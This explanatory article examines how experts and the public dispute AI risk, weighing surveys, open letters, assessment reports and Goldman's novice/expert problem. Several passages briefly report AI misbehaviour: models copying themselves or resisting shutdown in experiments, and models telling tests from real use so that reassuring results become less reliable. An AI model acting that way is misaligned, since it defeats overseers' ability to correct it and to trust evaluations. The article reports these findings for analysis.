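# How public disputes over expert opinion on AI risk are conducted and answered

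## What is disputed and who counts as an expert

AI researchers argue publicly about AI risk with advocates, politicians, company executives and public intellectuals, and often with each other, in open letters, debates, legislative hearings and on social media. AI risk means the possibility of serious harm from AI, ranging from present misuse and accidents to the loss of human control. The fiercest exchanges concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Nearly everyone involved appeals at some point to expert opinion. These appeals are hard to check because experts agree on only some parts of the subject, and because the disputants disagree about who the experts are.

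The modern dispute developed around *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book warning that AI could cause human extinction. It reached a mass audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In May many well-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 the dispute extended to legislation, notably SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. By 2025 some experts expected AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others thought it an important but normal technology. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites this split as its example of "immense disagreement". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds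 It, Everyone Dies* the same year. Attention surged again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction.

### Three questions that run together

People dispute whether AI can cause serious harm, how probable a catastrophe is, and what governments and companies should do about it. In most public exchanges, they move from one of these questions to another without saying so. A person can believe that AI can cause serious harm, consider a catastrophe very improbable, and still want strict regulation, while someone who considers a catastrophe likely can oppose every proposed law.

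Experts largely agree that the risks of AI are real. Even a 2026 essay in Prospect that criticizes talk of extinction as a distraction calls the risks "very real" and lists disinformation, lost jobs and disruption of essential internet services among them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds whose participants see one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 5 per cent for every risk, even assuming cost-effective precautions.

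In that study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, so quoting the finding loosely would make it sound like agreement on doom. The experts also rated only the risks in which they had expertise, which may favour people who take a given risk seriously. Saeri and colleagues point to forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and whose participants put the probability between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. Changing the definition can turn an answer to the first question into an answer to the second.

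There is no agreement on the second question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public estimates of the chance of "doom" that range from under 0.01 per cent, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy. The list is second-hand, and the people on it did not all mean the same thing by doom. Some meant extinction and others permanent disempowerment, which explains part of the gap but could not plausibly explain all of a ten-thousand-fold difference.

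The answer to the third question is mixed. The panel of Saeri and colleagues largely agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governments carry the main responsibility. But when panel members named their three greatest concerns, no more than 27 per cent chose any one risk. Some of this disagreement stems from the second question. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the arguments about AI risk on a popular interview podcast and concluded that the speakers differed mainly over causes and predictions, and less over morals. The arguments people make on a podcast may not be the reasoning that led them to their opinions, so this is evidence about the public dispute more than about its participants. Even if everyone agreed on a forecast, they would still have to decide how much a society should give up to remove a one per cent chance of disaster. That is a question of values, and training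 in computer science gives nobody special authority on it.

An expert consensus is a claim that nearly all qualified people accept after examining the evidence. A majority view is not a consensus, and neither is the median of a survey, since few respondents may hold a view close to it. Scepticism means doubting a claim while saying what evidence would remove the doubt. Denial means rejecting a well-supported claim on terms that no evidence could satisfy. Putting the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand does not make someone a denier, because there is no well-supported figure to reject. Someone who insists that AI cannot help a criminal write malware, and dismisses every demonstration as staged, is much closer to denial. A campaigner who says that "the experts" expect a ten per cent chance of extinction is also wrong, because there is no expert consensus on that figure.

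### Why climate science is a poor model

The language of consensus and denial comes largely from disputes over climate change and vaccines, where the evidence supports it better than in disputes over AI risk. Climate scientists have a long record of temperatures and a physical theory of how certain gases trap heat. Vaccine researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

Loss of control, the event that worries people most about AI, has never been observed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as a situation in which advanced systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". There is no historical frequency from which to estimate its probability, and no accepted theory to use instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists gaps that include the lack of detailed models of how the threat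 would unfold and of thresholds at which a system would be dangerous enough to require mandatory precautions. Capabilities may also combine in ways that researchers do not yet understand. The report concludes that the evidence cannot reliably establish whether or how present capabilities would lead to a loss of control.

Worried researchers and sceptics accept few tests in common. Researchers can measure whether a model copies itself to another machine or resists an attempt to shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such results as evidence about components, not as proof that a present system could cause a full loss of control. The two sides can therefore accept the same experiment but disagree about what it implies. Reassuring results are also less reliable because some models can tell a test from ordinary use, as the *International AI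 Safety Report 2026* notes.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and reached consensus through sustained work in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It suggests that AI researchers begin by agreeing on procedures. For instance, they could agree to judge an openly released model by the risk it adds to what already exists, even while they dispute how large that addition is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, has a related mandate to document both consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The comparison with climate science is a good answer to anybody who thinks consensus is impossible, but a panel can only assess evidence that somebody has gathered, and the measurements needed here are still missing.

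### Who claims authority

Machine-learning researchers design and train the systems and know what current methods can do and where they fail, but many know little about the argument for catastrophic risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts, but the correlation doesn't establish that reading about safety raises concern, since people who are already concerned may be more likely to read about it.

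Safety researchers know that literature and the experiments that go with it. In Field's sample, they knew slightly less than the other participants about some standard machine-learning topics, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so the comparison is only suggestive. Many presumably chose the work because the danger already seemed real to them, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

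Laboratory staff have firsthand knowledge of unreleased models, internal tests and safety decisions that outsiders learn of late or never. But they are in much the same position as other informed people when estimating the odds of extinction, and the essay in Prospect complains, fairly, that in September 2026 the press hardly examined where the numbers from Anthropic's researchers came from. Forecasters base their claim to authority on their track record. The best of them, called superforecasters, have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, but mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

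Scholars of present social harms come from research on algorithmic bias and from the social study of science. They know how institutions use technical systems and who suffers from the errors. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes their dispute with safety researchers. The harms scholars complain that they lose money and attention to speculative dangers, while the safety researchers complain that their arguments are dismissed as a fetish or a religion. The essay says that these camps are overlapping stereotypes, and that the main real difference between them is how likely each thinks it is that AI will escape control, which is the second question above.

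None of these groups is expert in the whole subject, and the builders' claim to expertise needs particular scrutiny because audiences accept it so readily. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. A forecast of catastrophe has to cover the growth of capabilities, but also who will deploy the systems, what attackers will try and how governments will react. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that people might give up control on purpose by releasing highly autonomous systems. A researcher cannot predict that decision from knowledge of neural networks. Builders have also misjudged the pace of progress in their own field. According to Prospect, some of the field's founders in the 1950s expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades. More recently, the release of ChatGPT showed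 researchers that AI had progressed further than they had thought.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further and cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are no more accurate than those of novices, or than chance. This is too blunt as a rule for all of AI, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model can write working malware can run the code it writes. The warning does fit the second question, which nobody can test directly.

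### A layperson between two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described a layperson who faces two experts with incompatible answers and has no opinion in the field that they trust enough to settle the question. He proposed five sources of evidence the layperson could use to choose between the experts.

An outsider can first look at the experts' arguments. Many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether they are true. But an outsider can notice when one expert rebuts each piece of the rival's evidence and the rival never offers a rebuttal, and can take that as a sign that the first expert knows more. This sign can mislead, since a practised debater or a coached witness can give the same impression.

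The second source is the agreement of other experts, and here Goldman shows with a little probability theory why a head count misleads. Let H be the disputed claim and suppose that expert X believes it. The weight of that evidence is a ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

A second believer, Y, multiplies this by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

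If Y would follow X whether or not H is true, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If X's ratio is 3, adding a thousand such followers leaves the combined ratio at 3, while adding one equally reliable colleague who reached the view independently raises it to 9. Y doesn't have to work in isolation to add evidence, as long as Y checks X's reasons and would have objected to a bad one. The weight of a long list of signatures on a letter about AI therefore depends on how many signatories examined the question for themselves, which readers can't tell from the list.

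The third source is credentials and the assessments of people who know the field. Goldman regards these as another form of agreement, because people certify an expert partly for sharing their methods and basic beliefs. The fourth source is evidence of interests and bias. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of papers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of papers sponsored by drug companies. Outsiders find it harder to see a bias that a whole discipline shares.

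Goldman thinks the fifth source, the expert's track record, may be the best. An outsider who cannot check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse far in the future can still see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day, if they are in the right place. Repeated successes show that the expert has some special way of knowing, even to people who could never reproduce it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of working out by themselves which expert to trust, but argues for giving up the problem altogether. Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and he offered no procedure that always identifies the right expert.

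*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), classifies people by the kind of knowledge they have of a field. Some have no expertise. Others have contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the science, or interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who contribute. Collins had acquired interactional expertise by studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. People without formal qualifications can also have expertise. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, local sheep farmers knew things about their animals and land that government scientists needed but were reluctant to hear.

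Both schemes apply to a disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Hinton has given a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. LeCun's reported figure is under 0.01 per cent.

A layperson cannot choose between Hinton and LeCun on credentials. Hinton later won a Nobel prize, but it was for building AI, not for predicting its consequences. Their arguments help a little. Many of Field's respondents disagree about whether future systems will be tools without goals or will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and a layperson can follow that issue but can hardly settle it. Other experts fall on both sides. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of five academics asked by The Conversation said no, but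 an editor picked the five, so they are not a representative sample. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, while LeCun spent years leading AI research at Meta. This difference in interests slightly favours Hinton, but it does not make LeCun wrong, and talk of existential risk can also serve technology companies by making their products sound powerful.

Track records ought to decide between the two men, but here they can't. Both backed neural networks, which now plainly work, and neither has a record of predicting extinctions. Goldman's method requires outsiders to check a forecast against the event, as they can with an eclipse. Nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, and a forecast of survival can be confirmed only gradually. Outsiders could still score the two men on nearer-term predictions, such as what a given type of system will be able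 to do by a given date, if both would commit to some.

In Collins and Evans's terms, Hinton and LeCun have contributory expertise in machine learning. They have at most interactional expertise in how states and companies behave under competition, which both forecasts also depend on. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to offer on how to decide which fields are relevant, and that decision is itself disputed in the case of AI. In September 2026 the linguist Emily Bender objected to news coverage that treated industry insiders as the experts and either ignored their critics or labelled them "sceptics". Her objection bears on how much weight Hinton's reputation should give his estimate, though it does not show that the estimate is too high. He and LeCun can both speak with authority about what neural networks do, but each man's percentage needs its own supporting argument.

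## Finding out what the experts agree on

A survey puts the same question to many researchers at once, so an outsider doesn't have to choose between Hinton and LeCun. But its result depends heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Within a year of each other, two large surveys of AI researchers produced headlines that half of them see a serious chance of catastrophe and that hardly any of them worry about it. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from differences between the questions.

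### The AI Impacts survey

Campaigners and journalists most often quote figures from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project on the future of AI. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, her team surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The latest survey went out in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six conferences and journals. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

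Each respondent received one of three versions of the question about catastrophe. The general version asked how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, another version covered only catastrophes that result from human inability to control advanced systems, and the third only those within the next 100 years. On the general version, the mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2 per cent. About 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports the same rounded mean, median and number of answers in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

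The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five respondents answer 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent, the median is 10 and the mean is 18.2, much as in the survey. If the most worried of the five changes 50 to 90, the mean rises to 26.2 and the median stays at 10. So the mean partly reflects how worried the most worried respondents are, while the median shows where the middle of the group lies. A speaker can fairly quote either if they say which it is. Quoting the shares is better, since they show that about half the respondents were below 10 per cent and about a quarter were at 25 or above.

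The median on the general question had been 5 per cent in 2023, so it doubled in about a year. The mean hardly moved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, compares its own results with a 2023 mean of 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 answers. People tend to give round numbers, and few choose anything between 5 and 10. If 48 per cent of a group answer 10 or more one year and 51 per cent do so the next, the median rises from 5 to 10 although that share has grown by only three percentage points.

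Another reason for caution about the doubling is that one of the two narrower versions of the question already had a median of 10 per cent in 2023, while the general version had a median of 5. A narrower event cannot be likelier than the broader one that contains it, so a gap of this size can arise between random groups in the same year. The pool of respondents also changed, as the response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent. There is also evidence of a real change, since the team kept the questions almost identical and respondents' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. Concern probably rose somewhat, but it certainly didn't double.

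*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 round already gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome and a 20 per cent chance to an extremely good one. All the answers from 2024 predate the models and incidents of the past two years, so they cannot be a reaction to those events.

People who quote the number in public quickly drop its qualifications. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, gave the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the question also covered disempowerment that leaves people alive. AI Impacts itself acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and suspects from their written comments that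 the share is low. Journalists had made the same mistake with the previous round. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

A second 10 per cent figure adds to the confusion. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. That is one person's estimate, and it covers a narrower event and a much shorter period than the survey did. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened the period further, to "this decade". A listener who hears "ten per cent" from both sources may wrongly think that a survey has confirmed Hubinger's view.

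Even a correctly quoted figure can depend heavily on how the survey question was framed. When Grace's team asked in 2024 for the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2042. When the team asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the median was 2098. The definitions differ, but they don't obviously explain a 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

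Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual format. Grace doubts that this undermines her result. She points out that anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible could type 0 or 1, and that respondents who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her argument is a reasonable defence of the claim that respondents meant something well above zero, but it does little to show that 10 per cent is more accurate than 3 per cent.

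### What non-response allows

Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Of the 19,874 invitees, 1,489 gave an answer about catastrophe. About 759 of these put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and about 730 put it lower. Nobody knows what the other 18,385 think. If all of them would have answered below 10 per cent, the share of invitees at 10 per cent or more is

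759 ÷ 19,874 ≈ 3.8 per cent

If all of them would have answered 10 per cent or more, it is

(759 + 18,385) ÷ 19,874 ≈ 96.3 per cent

From the numbers alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 96 per cent. The team invited some people on its list by mistake. If such mistakes were as common among people who didn't reply as among those who did, the eligible group shrinks to about 15,300, and the range narrows only to about 5 to 95 per cent.

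These limits assume nothing at all about the people who stayed silent, and neither extreme is believable. It is more useful to work out how lopsided the response would have to be to mislead. Suppose that researchers who give 10 per cent or more are k times as likely to answer as the others. The true share, p, is then

p = 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.49k)

If worried researchers are twice as likely as others to answer the survey, their true share is 34 per cent, and if they are three times as likely, it is 26 per cent. If they are only half as likely, it is 68 per cent. For the true share to be as low as 10 per cent, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to answer. Even a modest bias would therefore undermine the claim that half of all AI researchers see a 10 per cent risk, but the bias would have to be enormous for the worried group to be only a small minority.

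Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they were not a sample of researchers.

Grace's team tried to prevent this by keeping the topic vague. Most of the team's evidence comes from the 2023 round, when the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts, about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. Around 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not come up until the third.

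The strongest evidence comes from a comparison within the sample. The team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent chose the highest answer, "a great deal", which puts a rough ceiling on the number of committed safety researchers. People who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of worry about extinction. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample, so campaigners packing the survey cannot explain that figure. But the finding also weakens the survey, because an estimate reached with hardly any thought is poor evidence of expertise on the question.

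The known differences between groups also bias the survey results in different directions. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and among those who did, median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were higher.

Critics replied that a response rate of 15 per cent cannot exclude serious bias, however carefully the team words its invitation, and noted that some medical journals ask for more than 60 per cent. They expected respondents to be younger, more often academic and more familiar with the earlier surveys than non-respondents. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 per cent and an expected rate of about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that the rate is ordinary but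 does not rule out bias.

The critics have a little direct evidence. In 2024 the team gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, and twelve used it. Two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI and a loss of attention to "systemic problems". The absence of unworried researchers like these would inflate the result, but two people cannot show how many others there are. In the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rightly pressed a critic to say how large the bias might be.

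The two sides nearly agree on how to find out. The critic in that discussion suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and paying them about 100 dollars each, to raise the response rate. AI Impacts, which normally pays 50 dollars, has since mentioned paying some respondents much more as a way to estimate the bias. If the better-paid group responded at a much higher rate and its median did not change, the objection would be much weaker. The 51 per cent from 2024 needs this check more than the earlier medians did, because correcting for even a very small bias could bring it below half.

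### Why other surveys produced opposite headlines

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to 99,516 people with recent preprints in four AI-related fields. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), analyses 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries, more than three quarters of whom worked in universities or research organisations. The team deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. Instead, they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. A researcher sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

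No single worry dominated the survey. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1), while existential risk came to 3.4 per cent. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not".

The open question does not fully support that answer. It shows what comes to people's minds first, but not how many of the other 97 per cent consider an existential catastrophe unlikely. A researcher can give catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still name misinformation as the chief worry, because misinformation is happening now.

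The results also depend on how the answers were labelled. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk, although Grace's question would have covered much of both. Together the three come to at most 8.4 per cent, about the same as misinformation. But merging labels would raise the totals for other worries too. Karanam reports that nearly a quarter of responses mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. On any fair grouping, far fewer responses mentioned loss of control than mentioned how people might use AI.

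The two teams have criticised each other's methods, and both make some fair points. O'Donovan and colleagues say that Grace's survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides their uncertainty. They also note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that the London team had a response rate of only 4 per cent, reported no effort to measure non-response and left out a fifth of the completed surveys.

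The London paper reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis covers only 4.3 per cent of the invitees. The exclusions are less suspicious than they sound, since the team kept only respondents who had ticked a consent form, and Grace's team removed 23 per cent of its responses in 2024. About 126 people named existential risk, so allowing for non-response, the share among all invitees could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 per cent. Non-response is therefore as strong a reason to dismiss the London paper's 3 per cent as the 51 per cent.

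The largest survey isn't necessarily the one to prefer. AI Impacts wrongly describes its 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and the London team had already surveyed 4,260.

Respondents in both surveys worried more about human misuse of AI than about rogue machines. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of Grace's respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread over the next thirty years, and 77 per cent in large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 per cent said the same of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, authoritarian control and growing inequality. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46 per cent. Grace's respondents still gave rogue machines a probability that most people would find alarming.

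Experts can be optimistic about AI and still worry about it. About 87 per cent of the London respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them. In Grace's 2023 round, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

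Field asked 111 experts whether they agreed with a series of statements, and 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who put the risk at one per cent and people who put it at fifty can both accept that statement, so the high agreement reveals little about how likely the experts think a catastrophe is. The sample is also too small and too academic to represent AI experts as a whole.

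One researcher could appear in all three results without contradicting herself. She could tell Grace that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, tell the London team that misinformation worries her most, and agree with Field's statement. She would then count towards three headlines: that half of researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe, that 97 per cent have other priorities, and that nearly four in five want their colleagues to be concerned.

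The definition of catastrophe can produce the same effect. The panel in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as now. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent. These figures look far gloomier than Grace's result, but a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk above or below 10 per cent.

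More recent polls are small. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible, and 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible, that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Still, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Respondents rated plausibility rather than giving probabilities, and a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way, even without non-response bias.

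A headline about the same poll's policy results depends on which answers the writer adds up. Playtech led with the nearly 40 per cent who wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, probably from the same data. In Grace's survey of late 2024, 34 per cent preferred a faster pace over the next five years, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Opinion may have shifted since, but the polls differ in sample and wording, so they cannot establish whether it has.

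The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that they were sharply split. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to give any estimate. A survey that requires a number makes people in this third group guess or leaves them out, so its average looks better informed than it is.

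### What letters and assessment reports add

A signed letter names researchers who hold a view, so it can disprove a claim that no serious researcher holds it. It cannot show that most researchers do, because readers never learn how many people saw the text and declined to sign. A survey's answers are anonymous, but it gives some idea of how many people did not reply.

The meaning of a signature depends on the text signed. The pause letter of March 2023 asked for a specific policy, so a researcher who feared extinction but thought a pause unworkable had reason not to sign, while one who cared mainly about misinformation had reason to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published two months later, called only for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority" and gave neither a probability nor a policy. The organisation explains on the statement's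 page that it kept the text short because people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one per cent could honestly sign it. The list of signatories shows that people within the field also take extinction seriously, but not that they think it likely.

In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing in the United Kingdom, responded with its own open letter. More than 1,300 people signed the letter, which called AI a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. This shows that the profession is not united in alarm. But many of the society's members work in information technology generally and not in AI research, so comparing the number of signatures on the two lists does not reveal the balance of expert opinion.

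Later letters have the same limits as evidence of expert agreement. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories include researchers such as Hinton and public figures such as Prince Harry, so the total number of signatures measures the breadth of the coalition. Readers of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, likewise need to check exactly what its text commits signatories to and which signatories have studied the question.

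Interviews with insiders resemble letters in this respect. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published conversations with twelve current and former staff of leading AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania reports that Palisade openly says it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence of what these twelve people think and why.

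The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is an assessment report, for which a large group of experts reviewed the research under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The experts described what the evidence supports and where it runs out, but did not vote on a probability. People who would give Grace very different numbers can accept the same account of an experiment. Such a report is the best place to look for agreement on facts, but it is of little use for finding out how many experts expect a disaster.

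*International AI Safety Report 2026* deals with dissent partly through a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. Contributors to an earlier edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), were more direct about their differences, writing that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and precautions. This arrangement lets people with opposed views work on one document without a false compromise. It also means that a campaigner cannot count every contributor as a supporter of every sentence, and that a sceptic cannot claim the chair wrote down only his own opinion.

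### Sorting the claims

Few claims meet the strict definition of an expert consensus. Support for more safety research is close to a settled majority view. In Grace's 2024 survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted more, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68 per cent in an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, up from 47 per cent in 2016. The 2021 paper defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which few engineers would oppose. In the table, "majority view" means a majority of those who answered, because non-response makes all these shares uncertain for the field as a whole.

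| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI already causes some harm, for instance through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs | Consensus | Contributors to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* stated it jointly despite their other disagreements |
| AI can have a positive effect on people's lives | Consensus | Fewer than 1 per cent of respondents denied it in the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues |
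| AI safety research deserves more support | Majority view | 72 per cent in late 2024, according to Portfolio |
| AI's spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | Majority view | 83 per cent in the same survey |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them | Majority view | 87 per cent in the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues |
| The chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is at least 10 per cent | Open dispute | 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents, a margin that a slight non-response bias would erase |
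| The chance of literal extinction is 10 per cent, or any other particular figure | Open dispute | Grace's question combines extinction with disempowerment, and individual estimates differ enormously |
| AI development should slow down | Open dispute | 34 per cent for slower and 34 per cent for faster in late 2024; nearly 40 per cent for slowing in the October 2026 poll that Playtech reports |
| Human-level general AI already exists | Open dispute | 22.3 per cent said so in the October 2026 poll, and 52.4 per cent thought that reaching it needs a fundamental breakthrough |

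## Telling disagreement from denial and selective evidence

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ so much that nobody can identify a denier by their estimate. How a person argues is more revealing. Researchers who study the rejection of climate science, evolution and vaccines have identified five techniques common to all three disputes. People use the same techniques to dismiss AI risk and to exaggerate it.

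### Five techniques, on both sides

*Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) introduced public health researchers to the five techniques, known by their initials as FLICC: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry-picking and conspiracy theories. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (Zanartu, Cook and colleagues, 2024) gives short definitions for use on climate claims, and these fit claims about AI with little change.

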